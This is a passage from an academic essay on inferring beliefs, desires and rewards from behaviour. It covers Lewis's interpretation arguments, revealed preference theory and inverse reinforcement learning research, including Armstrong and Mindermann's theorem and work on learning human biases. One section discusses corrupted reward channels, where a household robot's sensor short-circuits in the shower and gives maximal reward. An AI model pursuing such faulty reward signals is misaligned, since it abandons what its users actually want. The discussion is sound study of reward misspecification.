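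Lewis (1983), in *Philosophical Papers*, also said that he had been wrong to ask the interpreter to consider Karl alone. He compared Karl to a mass-produced calculator. A particular hardware state stores the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of what that state does in calculators of that model. If a defect gives the state unusual effects in one calculator, we still say that the number is in the register. Similarly, Karl might want fame because he is in a state that works as a desire for fame in most people, even if it doesn't work that way in him. An interpreter must therefore find the assignment of beliefs and desires to physical states that best fits people in general. She must also decide which group Karl belongs to, and Lewis accepted that this question might not have a definite answer.

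### Worlds that no evidence could tell apart

Lewis then showed that absurd interpretations can pass the test of fit. He called two worlds equivalent if the agent has the same evidence and behaves the same way in both. Worlds that are equivalent to one another form a cell. Fit depends only on each cell's total probability and average utility, so an interpreter can redistribute probabilities and utilities among the worlds in a cell as long as those two figures stay the same.

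Elliott gives figures for a cell of three worlds. Suppose, for example, the worlds differ only in what exists on a planet so distant that the agent will never learn anything about it.

| The distant planet has | First interpretation: degree of belief | First interpretation: utility | Second interpretation: degree of belief | Second interpretation: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no life | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | 7 |
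| moss | 0.2 | 6 | 0.3 | 7 |
| a civilisation | 0.3 | 9 | 0 | 5 |

On the first interpretation, she thinks a civilisation the likeliest of the three and wants it most. On the second, she is certain that there is no civilisation and would like one least. Both give the cell a total probability of 0.6. Its expected utility on the first is

(0.1 × 3 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.3 × 9) / 0.6 = 4.2 / 0.6 = 7,

and on the second it is

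(0.3 × 7 + 0.3 × 7 + 0 × 5) / 0.6 = 4.2 / 0.6 = 7.

New evidence cannot distinguish the two interpretations, because it rules out either all three worlds or none. If it ruled out only one, her evidence in that world would differ from her evidence in the other two, and the three would not be equivalent. Suppose she sees a dark sky, as she does in all three worlds, and had given this a probability of 0.8. Conditionalising divides the probability of every remaining world by 0.8. The first interpretation now gives the three worlds probabilities of 0.125, 0.25 and 0.375, and the second gives them 0.375, 0.375 and 0. The total is 0.75 on both, and the average utility is still 7.

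Her behaviour cannot separate the two interpretations either, because she acts in the same way in all three worlds. Suppose that in these worlds she sees a dark sky and takes her umbrella. Suppose also that the worlds in which she sees a dark sky and leaves it have an average utility of 4, that under a clear sky the average is 4 for taking it and 5 for leaving it, and that the two interpretations agree about all these other worlds. Then on both interpretations she takes the umbrella when the sky is dark, since 7 is more than 4, and leaves it when the sky is clear. If an act is possible in several cells, its expected utility is the average of its expected utilities in those cells, weighted by the cells' probabilities, and those probabilities are also the same on both interpretations.

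Giving her a telescope would not help, because the worlds in which she looks through it are already sorted into cells by what she sees, and each cell still contains worlds that differ in ways she cannot see through it.

The two interpretations agree about everything she will ever witness or do, whereas the rival interpretations of the job applicant disagreed about whether she was likely to get the job, which she would soon find out. Elliott stresses that the argument about cells does not show that evidence and behaviour settle the agent's beliefs about things she does witness. Interpretations A and B of the umbrella case differ about the rain, yet they predict the same act however the sky changes.

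The method used for the distant planet works for anything the agent will never find out. Take a woman who sends money to relieve a famine abroad and never hears what became of it. On the natural interpretation, she believes to degree 0.9 that it will feed people, which has a utility of 10 for her, and to degree 0.1 that it will make things worse, which has a utility of 0. The interpreter can swap both the probabilities and the utilities, so that she believes to degree 0.9 that her gift will make the famine worse and wants this outcome, which now has a utility of 10. The expected utility of giving is 9 in both cases. Lewis had this kind of swap in mind when he considered worlds where everything the agent does not observe is nasty, and worlds where the patterns she has observed break down everywhere else.

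He called the simplifications in his argument "dire", since he had left out intentions, limits on logical ability and changes in the agent's basic values, but he conjectured that putting them back would not rescue the test. Elliott finds one case where it might. Suppose a man comes to care more and more about his partner's welfare only if he is confident that he is in a loving relationship. Two interpretations of him might agree about everything he does at first, but on one of them he grows less confident of being loved the more time the couple spend together. His values would then develop differently on the two interpretations, which would eventually predict different acts. Elliott doubts that people's values change regularly enough for this to remove most of the rivals. He adds that if values can change at random, even more interpretations will fit.

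### Bubbles

Williams (2016), in *Representational Scepticism*, works out how far this freedom extends. In his example, Karl sees a pile of banknotes on the far end of a seesaw, beyond his reach. He hits the near end, the notes fly up and he catches them. The natural explanation is that he wants to be rich in an ordinary world and believes he lives in one. But he would have just as good a reason to hit the seesaw if he believed that things behave normally only within a few hundred miles of him, and wanted to be rich in a world like that.

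Williams uses "bubble" for the part of the world that fixes what an agent perceives and does. For any world, there is another with the same bubble and nothing outside it. The two worlds are in the same cell, so an interpreter can move all the probability from the first to the second, provided the second gets the cell's average utility. If the interpreter does this for every world, the agent is certain that there is nothing beyond her surroundings. Alternatively, the interpreter can assign probabilities and utilities to nothing more specific than a whole cell, in which case the agent has no opinion about whether there is anything outside the bubble and does not care. Both interpretations predict everything she does.

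The size of the bubble depends on what counts as evidence and action. Someone who throws stones from a mountaintop may start an avalanche that smashes houses far below. If smashing the houses is one of her actions and the stars overhead are part of what she sees, her bubble is enormous. If she strictly perceives only patterns of colour and only tries to move her arm, it is hardly bigger than she is. Williams thinks that any view of perception leaves some bubble. He also shows that the argument works without the unrealistic assumption that experience makes people certain of things. An experience might only raise the agent's confidence that there is a dagger in front of her to 0.9, and the result is the same as long as experience never directly changes the relative probabilities of worlds within a cell.

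The choice of decision theory matters more. Lewis's argument used Jeffrey's theory, which ranks an act by how welcome the news of it would be. Lewis preferred causal decision theory, which ranks an act by what it would bring about. For each set of background conditions that she cannot affect, the agent works out how good the act would be and weights the result by how likely she thinks the conditions are. Williams shows that swapping single worlds can change an act's expected utility under causal decision theory. His example is a politician deciding whether to announce progressive taxation. If we adjust his figures slightly, the swap changes her choice as well.

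Suppose she believes to degree 0.98 that the world is uniform, and to degree 0.02 that there is hellfire outside her bubble. In a uniform world, announcing the tax has a utility of 10 and keeping quiet has 0. If there is hellfire, announcing the tax has a utility of −100 and keeping quiet has −80. In causal decision theory, announcing the tax has an expected utility of 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (−100) = 7.8 and keeping quiet has 0.02 × (−80) = −1.6, so she announces it.

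Before deciding, she thinks she is as likely to announce the tax as not, whatever the background. The uniform world where she announces the tax therefore has a probability of 0.49, and the hellfire world where she announces it has a probability of 0.01. If the interpreter swaps the probabilities and utilities of these two worlds, the uniform and hellfire backgrounds each have a probability of 0.5. Announcing the tax is now worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45 and keeping quiet is worth 0.5 × (−80) = −40, so she should keep quiet. Her actual announcement would count against the swapped interpretation. In Jeffrey's theory the swap makes no difference, because the expected utility of announcing the tax is 7.8 both before and after.

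The argument works again if the interpreter swaps the two backgrounds entirely, including in the worlds where the politician keeps quiet. On this interpretation, the politician believes to degree 0.98 that there is hellfire all around, and finds that no worse than we find an ordinary world. Announcing the tax is worth 7.8 and keeping quiet −1.6, the same as originally. Causal decision theory therefore limits how an interpreter can construct a rival interpretation, but does not rule out absurd ones.

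If evidence and behaviour were all that counted, there would be no fact about whether anyone has ever thought about the stars, rather than only about a region around her in which things look as if there were stars. Williams points out that the eighteenth-century philosopher George Berkeley could have avoided this conclusion by denying that there is a world beyond experience. Neither Williams nor Lewis was tempted by that view. Both concluded that a correct interpretation must meet further constraints, and Lewis proposed favouring interpretations that ascribe reasonable attitudes with reasonably natural contents.

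### Other evidence and other options

Lewis's result seems to contradict Ramsey's and Savage's theorems, which give exactly one set of degrees of belief to an agent whose preferences obey their axioms. Elliott thinks we can't explain the conflict by pointing out that Lewis used Jeffrey's theory, which allows rivals anyway, or that the axioms require more acts than anyone could perform. Similar rivals exist in causal decision theory and in many theories like Savage's. An agent who cares about only two or three different outcomes might satisfy the demand for constant acts, and Lewis's argument would still apply to her.

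Elliott's explanation is that the theorems start from a complete ranking of options, which Lewis's interpreter does not have. She knows only what Karl would do if his evidence were different. She could infer from the ranking what he would choose if his options were different, provided his choices always matched it.

Suppose Karl can walk, drive, cycle or take the bus, and prefers them in that order, so he walks. To discover that he prefers driving to cycling, the interpreter needs to know what he would do if he had learned only that he would either drive or cycle. But his evidence consists of sights, sounds and other sensations. If he sees a flooded footpath, he learns that walking is difficult and also that it has rained heavily, which may change his opinion of cycling. Even if Karl could receive any proposition as evidence and make any proposition true, he would always choose the world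 he likes best among those his evidence left open, so the interpreter would learn how he ranks worlds, but not how he ranks less specific propositions, whose value depends on his beliefs.

An interpreter could use facts about what Karl would choose from other sets of options. Economists who use revealed preference theory do something like this. In a common version, someone prefers one option to another if and only if she would choose the first when only those two were available. If this were true, the interpreter could work out Karl's whole ranking two options at a time and then apply Ramsey's or Savage's theorem.

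Elliott argues that it is false, even for an ideally rational agent. Karl is cycling along a two-lane path, and another cyclist is coming towards him in his lane. He would rather change lanes than continue and let the other cyclist go round him, and he would rather continue than stop. If continuing and stopping are his only options, he must have learned that he can't change lanes, because otherwise he would still try to. Learning this may affect his other beliefs. He may suppose that the other cyclist can't change lanes either, in which case he will stop.

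Suppose that stopping is worth 3 to Karl, that continuing is worth 10 if the other cyclist goes round him and −50 if they collide, and that he is 90 per cent confident that the other cyclist will go round him. Continuing is then worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4, so he prefers it to stopping. If finding out that he can't change lanes reduces his confidence to 50 per cent, continuing is worth −20 and he stops. An interpreter who inferred his original preference from this choice would wrongly conclude that he had preferred stopping.

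Elliott accepts that the method is plausible when removing an option would hardly change the agent's beliefs. The Stanford students who chose between gambles for a few cents probably learned little about the world from seeing which gambles the experimenters offered. But an interpreter who wants all of Karl's beliefs needs his ranking of a huge range of options, and Karl would have to be in a very strange situation for most pairs of these to be the only two things he could do. Jeffrey's objection to Ramsey, about gambles that seem to put the rain under someone's control, was a special case of this problem.

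Defenders of revealed preference theory have mostly answered other objections. One is that the theory cannot do without mental states, because nobody can identify an agent's preferences from her choices without knowing what she believes about her options. Thoma (2021), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, replies that the theorist needs only a "limited mentalism". The theorist must take account of the agent's mind when describing the options, but can still treat preferences themselves as facts about behaviour. Another objection is that such preferences cannot explain choices, because they merely redescribe them and do not cause them. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that a theory can explain by unifying. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, argues that three ways of rehabilitating the theory all fail.

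A defender could extend Thoma's reply to the cyclist. Continuing when Karl knows he could have changed lanes and continuing when he knows he couldn't would count as different options, so his choices would not conflict. This would protect the claim that preferences are patterns in choice. It would not help an interpreter who wants to know whether Karl now prefers continuing to stopping, because he never chooses between just those two options as he now sees them. The interpreter would also have to know some of Karl's beliefs to describe his options, and his beliefs are what she is trying to find. This is much less of a problem for an economist, who can often take for granted how customers see the goods on a shelf.

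### What Lewis thought was left over

Lewis did not believe that two interpretations could satisfy every constraint perfectly and still disagree about Karl's beliefs, his desires or the truth conditions of his sentences. If someone proved that the known constraints allowed this, Lewis would conclude that "we have not yet found all the constraints", so no such proof could refute what he called his credo. His own argument about equivalent worlds is a proof of this kind, directed at the test of fit, and he responded by adding constraints. This response is sensible in the famine case, where it is very hard to believe that there is no fact about whether the woman wants people to eat. It is less compelling for small differences in degrees of belief.

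In *Philosophical Papers*, Lewis nevertheless considered what would follow if several schemes of interpretation tied for best. Karl's attitudes would be indeterminate wherever the schemes conflicted. We could credit him only with the attitudes on which they agree or, more daringly, with all the attitudes that any of them assigns. In the case of the distant planet, the agent would have no definite opinion about a civilisation there under the first option. Under the second, the agent would both consider it likely and be certain that it doesn't exist.

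Lewis accepted the other two kinds of indeterminacy. One is about language. Even if we know when each of Karl's sentences is true, there may be several equally good ways to divide the sentences into parts and give the parts meanings, as with "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit-part". The other occurs when no interpretation satisfies all the constraints and several compromises are equally good. Lewis suggested that the confused desires of a compulsive thief might be an example. The interpreter can give the thief a good reason for every theft by saying that he wants the things he steals, even if he throws them away and is sorry afterwards, but if she takes his regret as the better guide to what he wants, she has to say that he often acts against his desires.

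## When the agent may be irrational

Lewis's compulsive thief may often act against his own desires, and so may people who smoke every day while wishing they could stop. An interpreter who allows for such errors has to work out how the agent errs as well as what he believes and wants.

Computer scientists face the same task in inverse reinforcement learning, where the aim is to infer what an agent wants from its behaviour, often so that a machine can pursue the same goals on a person's behalf. Most methods assume that the agent acts optimally, or nearly so. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped this assumption and proved that the agent's behaviour is then compatible with any preferences.

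### Planners and rewards

A policy specifies what an agent does in every situation, including those that never arise. A reward function gives each act in each situation a value, here between −1 and 1, and plays roughly the role that utility did earlier. A planner is whatever turns a reward function into a policy, so it includes the agent's skill, biases, mistakes and any false beliefs. A planner and a reward function are compatible with a policy if the planner turns that reward function into exactly that policy.

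Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the interpreter already knows the agent's whole policy and what each act leads to, so she would learn nothing from watching further. The policy also covers habits and memories, because a situation can include everything that has happened to the agent so far.

They then prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner makes the two compatible. The one-line proof uses a planner that returns the agent's policy whatever reward function it receives. Because it returns that policy for the chosen reward function too, the two are compatible.

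The result doesn't depend on using a planner that ignores its input, which may seem like cheating. Another planner that works returns the agent's actual policy for the chosen reward function and, as a rational agent would, the best possible policy for every other one.

The second half of the theorem says that for any planner that could produce the agent's policy, some reward function makes it do so. An interpreter who insists that the agent is perfectly rational can therefore always find a reward function that fits, such as one that gives 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else.

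### Cake every evening

Consider a man who finds a cake on the table every evening and always eats some. Each of these pairs is compatible with what he does:

| Planner | How it chooses | Reward for eating | Reward for leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | the act with the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Weak-willed | eats any cake in sight, otherwise as the sound planner | 0 | 1 |
| Perverse | the act with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
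| Indifferent | eats cake whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |

Under the first pair, he likes cake. Under the second, he wants to be healthy but gives in to temptation. Under the third, he hates cake and always does what he hates, and under the last, he wants nothing. All four pairs predict that he eats cake every evening, but the right way to help him depends on which pair is true. A helper who believes the first pair should keep providing cake, and one who believes the second should hide it.

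A fifth pair is a belief–desire tradeoff of the original kind. The man wants to be healthy and chooses soundly, but he falsely believes that cake is good for him. In this framework, that belief is part of the planner.

More evidence from behaviour doesn't settle the question. Suppose he tells his friends that he wishes he could stop, and pays for a course on giving up sugar. Most people would now favour the weak-willed planner, but the sound planner would do the same things if the reward function gave 1 each to eating cake, complaining about it and paying for courses. The same difficulty arises in interpreting AI systems. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that an agent which keeps failing at a task may lack the ability rather than the goal.

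### Ambiguity when the planner is known

Behaviour leaves an agent's rewards ambiguous even if the interpreter knows how the agent plans. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000) assumes that the agent's behaviour is optimal and works out which reward functions would make it optimal. There are always several, because a reward of 0 for everything makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward function under which the agent's policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. According to the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they also thought that a reward function often describes behaviour much more briefly than a policy does.

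*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly which reward functions remain possible when the interpreter has unlimited data and knows the planner. One change that no behaviour can reveal is potential shaping. The interpreter gives each situation a number, called its potential. She then adds the potential of the new situation, discounted by one step, to the reward for each move and subtracts the potential of the old one.

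Suppose the man values a reward one step away at 0.9 of its value today, and the interpreter gives the kitchen a potential of 10 and every other room 0. He gains 9 for walking into the kitchen, loses 1 for each further step he spends there, and loses 10 for walking out. If he leaves at the next step, the loss is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 today and cancels the gain. If he stays forever, the losses are worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …, which also comes to 9. The new rewards never make one route better than another, so the interpreter cannot tell whether he enjoys walking into kitchens.

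If the agent is always optimal, the interpreter learns only which acts are best in each situation, so she cannot detect any change to the rewards that keeps the same acts best. She learns more from an agent who errs in a way she understands. In the usual model of noise, called Boltzmann rationality, the chance of an act rises exponentially with its value, so the frequency of his mistakes shows how much better one act is than another. According to Skalse and colleagues, the only two kinds of change she then cannot detect are potential shaping and moving reward between an act's possible outcomes without altering the average reward.

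Some biases can also help an observer infer what an agent wants. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person who can reach either of two rewards only by going near a hole. A rational person keeps away whatever the rewards are worth. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer learns which one is larger.

But the interpreter has to be right about how noisy the agent's choices are. Suppose the man chooses cake over fruit 88 per cent of the time. In the Boltzmann model, this fits a reward gap of 2 and a consistency of 1, or a gap of 0.5 and a consistency of 4, because only the product of the two affects his choices. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that a wrong assumption about the agent's randomness amounts to rescaling the reward. It also proves that if the demonstrator's behaviour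 is slightly off target, more demonstrations cannot remove the resulting bias, though the bias is no larger than the demonstrator's shortfall.

Rival reward functions of this older kind imply the same best behaviour for the agent in the environment where the interpreter observed him. Skalse and colleagues conclude that the ambiguity is mostly harmless if she only wants the best policy for that environment. It can become serious in environments where acts have different effects. They prove that a reward function that fits the old data perfectly can make almost any behaviour optimal there.

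The pairs in the cake example give different answers about what is best for the man in his own dining room. Armstrong and Mindermann add that watching an optimal agent in enough environments can remove much of the older ambiguity, but that this may not help when the planner is unknown.

### What a wrong reward can cost

Suppose a helper decides on each of ten evenings whether to serve cake. One reward function gives 1 for each evening with cake and 0 for each evening without it, and another reverses these values. If she serves cake on *k* evenings, she falls short of the best possible total by 10 − *k* under the first function and by *k* under the second. The two shortfalls add up to 10, so one of them is always at least 5, half the shortfall of the worst possible policy.

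This shortfall is called regret. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved the general result in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. Let rewards run from 0 to 1 over *t* steps, and let *M* be the best total anyone could achieve on a given reward function, *m* the worst, and *G* the total the helper achieves. Her regret is *M* − *G*. If each reward *r* is replaced with 1 − *r*, the best total is *t* − *m* and hers is *t* − *G*, so her regret is *G* − *m*. The two regrets add up to *M* − *m*, so at least one of them is at least half of that. When *M* − *m* is as large as possible, the helper's worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst policy.

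Everitt and colleagues were concerned with machines that have faulty reward signals. In one of their examples, standing in the shower short-circuits a household robot's sensor, which then gives the maximum reading. If the robot has no idea which readings are faulty, it cannot rule out that the shower really is good and that the reading it gets for baking cakes is wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the theorem to people by treating a biased person's behaviour as a faulty signal of what they want.

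A helper who serves cake on alternate evenings is guaranteed to lose at most half the attainable value, while one who commits to the wrong reward function can lose all of it. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a similar example, in which an agent does best by alternating between two states, and loses half the attainable value whichever state matters. This bound concerns the worst case, so it should worry only an interpreter who has no reason to think the opposite interpretation unlikely.

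### The simplest explanation

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Nobody would seriously believe that the man hates cake and always does what he hates, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor doesn't explain why, because this story isn't needlessly complicated.

They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out, which is called its Kolmogorov complexity. They then describe three absurd pairs that are compatible with any policy:

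- a planner that always returns the agent's policy, with a reward of 0 for everything;
- a greedy planner, which takes the act with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else;
- an anti-greedy planner, which takes the act with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else.

The three agents want nothing, want only to do whatever they do, and hate everything they do.

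None of the three absurd pairs needs a program much longer than the shortest one for a compatible pair. A program that writes out a compatible pair, however sensible, needs only a few more lines to apply the planner to the reward function, which gives the policy, and a few more to build any of the absurd pairs from the policy. If the simplest compatible pair takes a million bits and the extra lines take 500, each absurd pair takes at most 1,000,500.

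The second result is that every pair of a planner and a reward function has an opposite pair that produces the same policy. The opposite pair has a reward function with every sign reversed and a planner that reverses the signs back before doing what the original planner did. So if the sensible account of the man is that he wants health and is weak-willed, another account of about the same length is that he wants to be ill and is bad at pursuing illness.

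Both results depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair has the one-character program "0" and every other pair takes millions of characters. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call a language reasonable if the extra steps, such as applying a planner to a reward function or reversing a sign, never add more than a small number of bits, *c*. They leave how small *c* must be to intuition. The condition is mild because a greedy planner takes only a short loop in most actual languages.

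But even a small difference in program length may matter. The usual way to turn Occam's razor into probabilities halves the probability of an explanation for every extra bit, so an absurd pair 500 bits longer than the sensible one would be less probable by a factor of 2 to the power of 500. The proof shows that the absurd pairs are close to the shortest, but that is not enough to make them likely. The reversed pair is harder to rule out on length, because a programmer can often produce it by replacing "highest" with "lowest" and changing some signs, which may add nothing to the length.

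Other measures of simplicity do not obviously help. A measure that also counts running time seems to penalise the greedy pair, because the greedy planner has to run the policy once for each act it considers, but it does not penalise the pair with no rewards, which runs the policy only once. An interpreter could also exclude all three absurd pairs by requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that one could then use the first pair in half of all situations and the greedy pair in the other half.

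### Is the sensible pair more complex?

Armstrong and Mindermann prove these results for any reasonable language. They also conjecture that the sensible pair is much longer than the shortest, and they argue for this but don't prove it. If the sensible pair were the shortest, Occam's razor might still pick it out.

Their first reason is that a sensible pair must describe human error in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers, though irrelevant, affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. To account for this bias, a planner must specify how strong it is in each case and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The absurd pairs need no such information, because in the first two the agent never errs and in the third he is always as wrong as he can be.

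They also argue that the information is not already in the policy. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. People asked about a well-known puzzle in decision theory disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Judgements of someone's rationality therefore depend partly on who makes them. Finally, people have tried for thousands of years to find a simple way to infer someone's values from their behaviour, and nobody has succeeded.

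The argument may prove too much, because a similar one would imply that we cannot use Occam's razor to find the laws of nature. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions. A rival explanation starts with an empty universe and has a single law that lists everything that ever happens. Like the absurd pairs, this explanation is only slightly longer than the shortest program that generates the events. Yet few people conclude that Occam's razor fails in physics, because the shortest program may well be the one that uses the true laws, and the rival would then have to contain that program to generate its list.

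The same could be true of people. Perhaps the shortest program for the man's behaviour applies a sensible planner to sensible rewards, and each absurd pair is that program with something added. Showing that the sensible pair is complex doesn't rule this out, since his behaviour is complex too. Nor does showing that the pair contains more information than the policy, since the same is true of any particular way of generating a policy.

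A defender of the conjecture can reply that the sensible pair must both generate the man's behaviour and specify where that behaviour falls short of what he wants. If there were a simple way to compute his errors from his behaviour, specifying them would add almost no complexity, but nobody has found one. It is also far from clear that the shortest description of a brain would divide into a planner and a reward function at all. It might have dozens of parts, with no line between what the person wants and how he goes about getting it. These replies make the conjecture plausible, but they do not prove it.

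The comparison with physics also fails because a helper needs the explanation for more than prediction. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, considers two theories of gravity that make exactly the same predictions. No data will change their relative probability, but this doesn't matter in practice because a physicist can use either. Two opposite accounts of what the man wants also predict his behaviour equally well, but a helper cannot use them interchangeably.

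### What a policy leaves out

A policy specifies what an agent would do but not the process that produces its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann show why this matters with a poker example in an appendix. Alice holds cards that lose only if Bob has the two remaining tens, and he has been betting as if he had them. She could fold, but she calls, which ends the hand and gives the money to whoever has the better cards.

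She may want the money, and call because she works out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob, and call because she judges from his confidence that he has the better hand and hopes to flatter him by letting him win the money. The two accounts give her opposite desires and opposite beliefs about who will win, so both lead to the same action, as in the umbrella case.

If Alice were a computer program, a reader of her code might be able to tell the accounts apart. One program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. The reader still needs a reason to think that the variable labelled as her chance of winning represents that chance, and finding the equivalent in a human brain is harder. In ordinary life we might instead watch what Alice does when she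 knows Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that interpreting the result would already involve many assumptions about people.

The theorem therefore applies to an interpreter whose only evidence is the policy. Lewis's interpreter has more evidence, because she knows all the physical facts about Karl. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that she needs what they call normative assumptions. These concern what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable, and she cannot get them from observation. They infer that people share such assumptions, because people often agree in their judgements of one another.

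### Learning the errors from data

Some researchers have tried to learn an agent's errors and rewards together. They all have to restrict the planners they consider, and their results depend heavily on the restriction.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, allowed for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to overvalue rewards that are close in time. In a simple version, a reward *d* days away is worth its full value divided by 1 + *d*. Then $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the agent takes the $100. If both rewards are delayed by 30 days, the $100 is worth 3.23 and the $110 is worth 3.44, so the agent plans to wait for the $110 but switches to the $100 when the thirtieth day comes.

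Their simulated agent walks through a few streets with two doughnut shops, a vegetarian café and a noodle shop. In one episode he sets off along the shortest route to the café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. An agent who does not foresee his own temptation would do this if he valued the café more than the doughnuts, but not too much more. In another episode he reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop. He may be avoiding temptation, or he may have wanted noodles without knowing that the noodle shop was closed. The program calculates the probability of each combination of beliefs, desires, discounting and random error, so it can keep both explanations.

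In the last test the agent chose doughnuts twice and the café once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that he preferred the café, whereas a model without hyperbolic discounting inferred that he preferred doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same episodes, 54 per cent thought he preferred the café, but the margin of error was 7 points, so this may not reflect a majority view. The experiment compares the program with people's judgements, not with a known truth. Evans and colleagues considered only agents who pursue their rewards with certain familiar weaknesses, so the program never had to rule out the possibility that the agent hated what he chose.

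Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, wanted to avoid specifying the agent's biases in advance because they worried that a wrong guess could do harm. Suppose a student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. An observer who attributes this to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that he enjoys writing at night, when he had misjudged how long the work would take.

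Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to act as the planner. They assumed that the agent plans the same way in similar environments. This assumption is not enough by itself, because an agent who minimises the reversed rewards also plans consistently. So they added one of two further assumptions. One is that the interpreter already knows the rewards for some tasks and can learn the planner from those. The other is that the agent is close to optimal, in which case training starts from a network that imitates an optimal planner.

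They tested this on 8,000 simulated demonstrations in small mazes. The twelve demonstrators included short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident ones, and noisy versions of each. They scored each method by how much true reward an ideal planner would collect by pursuing the inferred rewards. On average, assuming the demonstrator was optimal gave 67 per cent of the maximum, and assuming Boltzmann noise gave 80 per cent. Learning the planner gave 90 per cent with some known rewards and 86 per cent with the optimal starting point.

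The figures for the demonstrator who really was optimal include a striking failure:

| Method | Share of the maximum reward | Correct predictions of the demonstrator's moves in new mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Assume an optimal planner | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Assume Boltzmann noise | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Learn the planner, some rewards known | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learn the planner, starting from optimal | 88.5% | 63.6% |
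| Learn the planner with neither aid | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The network with neither aid predicted the demonstrator's moves best, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless. This result, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, shows that an interpreter cannot treat good predictions as a sign that she has the rewards right.

Shah and colleagues were lukewarm about their own method. With an exact planner in place of the network, they obtained 98 per cent for the optimal demonstrator, so the approximation lost more than learning the biases gained. Learning did better in their fuller results, where the exact planner obtained only 9 per cent for a noisy demonstrator and the learned planners obtained about 90. All the demonstrators were simulated, so the experiment does not show how well the method would work with real people.

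More recent work mostly treats one of the unknowns as given to learn the other. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) takes the rewards as known and estimates what a driver fails to notice. In its simplest test, a driver gains 100 for reaching a goal, loses 100 for hitting a parked car and 10 for hitting a traffic cone, and may skid on ice. A driver with a moderate bias against noticing ice drives over one patch, and one with a strong bias drives over two and risks hitting the parked cars.

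Using 1,000 simulated drivers, they recovered a bias about cones more accurately than a bias about parked cars. Parked cars matter so much to the route that drivers attend to them whatever their bias, so the bias has little effect on their behaviour. The most dangerous biases may therefore be the hardest to measure. They also applied the method to simulated drivers in real traffic scenes recorded by the driverless-car company Waymo.

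Other work keeps the rewards unknown and models people's errors in more detail. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) assumes that people attend to some features of a task and neglect others, so it gives a demonstrator a separate level of reliability for each feature. The robot then asks for new demonstrations that focus on the neglected features and treats them as reliable about those features, which is reasonable if people can follow the instruction. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) studies people who rate language models' answers for training. It lets a rater's reliability vary with the answers being rated, whereas most earlier methods used a single fixed number. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still learning to do a task well, so it drops the earlier assumption that their policy stays the same.

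Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, ask whether an observer can tell that someone is biased. In their model, a user chooses repeatedly between options with unknown success rates, and the observer sees only the choices. Suppose the options succeed 60 and 20 per cent of the time, and the user notices every success but mistakes half of the failures for successes. He will experience success rates of 80 and 60 per cent, so he will choose exactly as an unbiased user would if those were the actual rates, however long the observer watches. She could rule out an unbiased user if she knew the actual rates, but in their model she cannot check them.

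They get a better result for confirmation bias, where the user discounts bad news about an option he already believes in. The observer can make the option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on it, while a biased user with a strong enough belief carries on. It is still an open question whether the observer could detect this bias by watching alone. The test can miss other biases. For example, a user who overlooks some successes but always recognises failures responds to a run of failures just as an unbiased user does.

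## Requiring that the beliefs and desires be reasonable

For decades, philosophers have proposed the kind of normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say an interpreter needs. Under most of these assumptions, if two interpretations fit the evidence equally well, the interpreter should prefer the one that ascribes more sensible beliefs and desires. Philosophers disagree about whether "sensible" means true, in agreement with the interpreter, or reasonable for someone in the agent's position.

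### Truth, agreement and humanity

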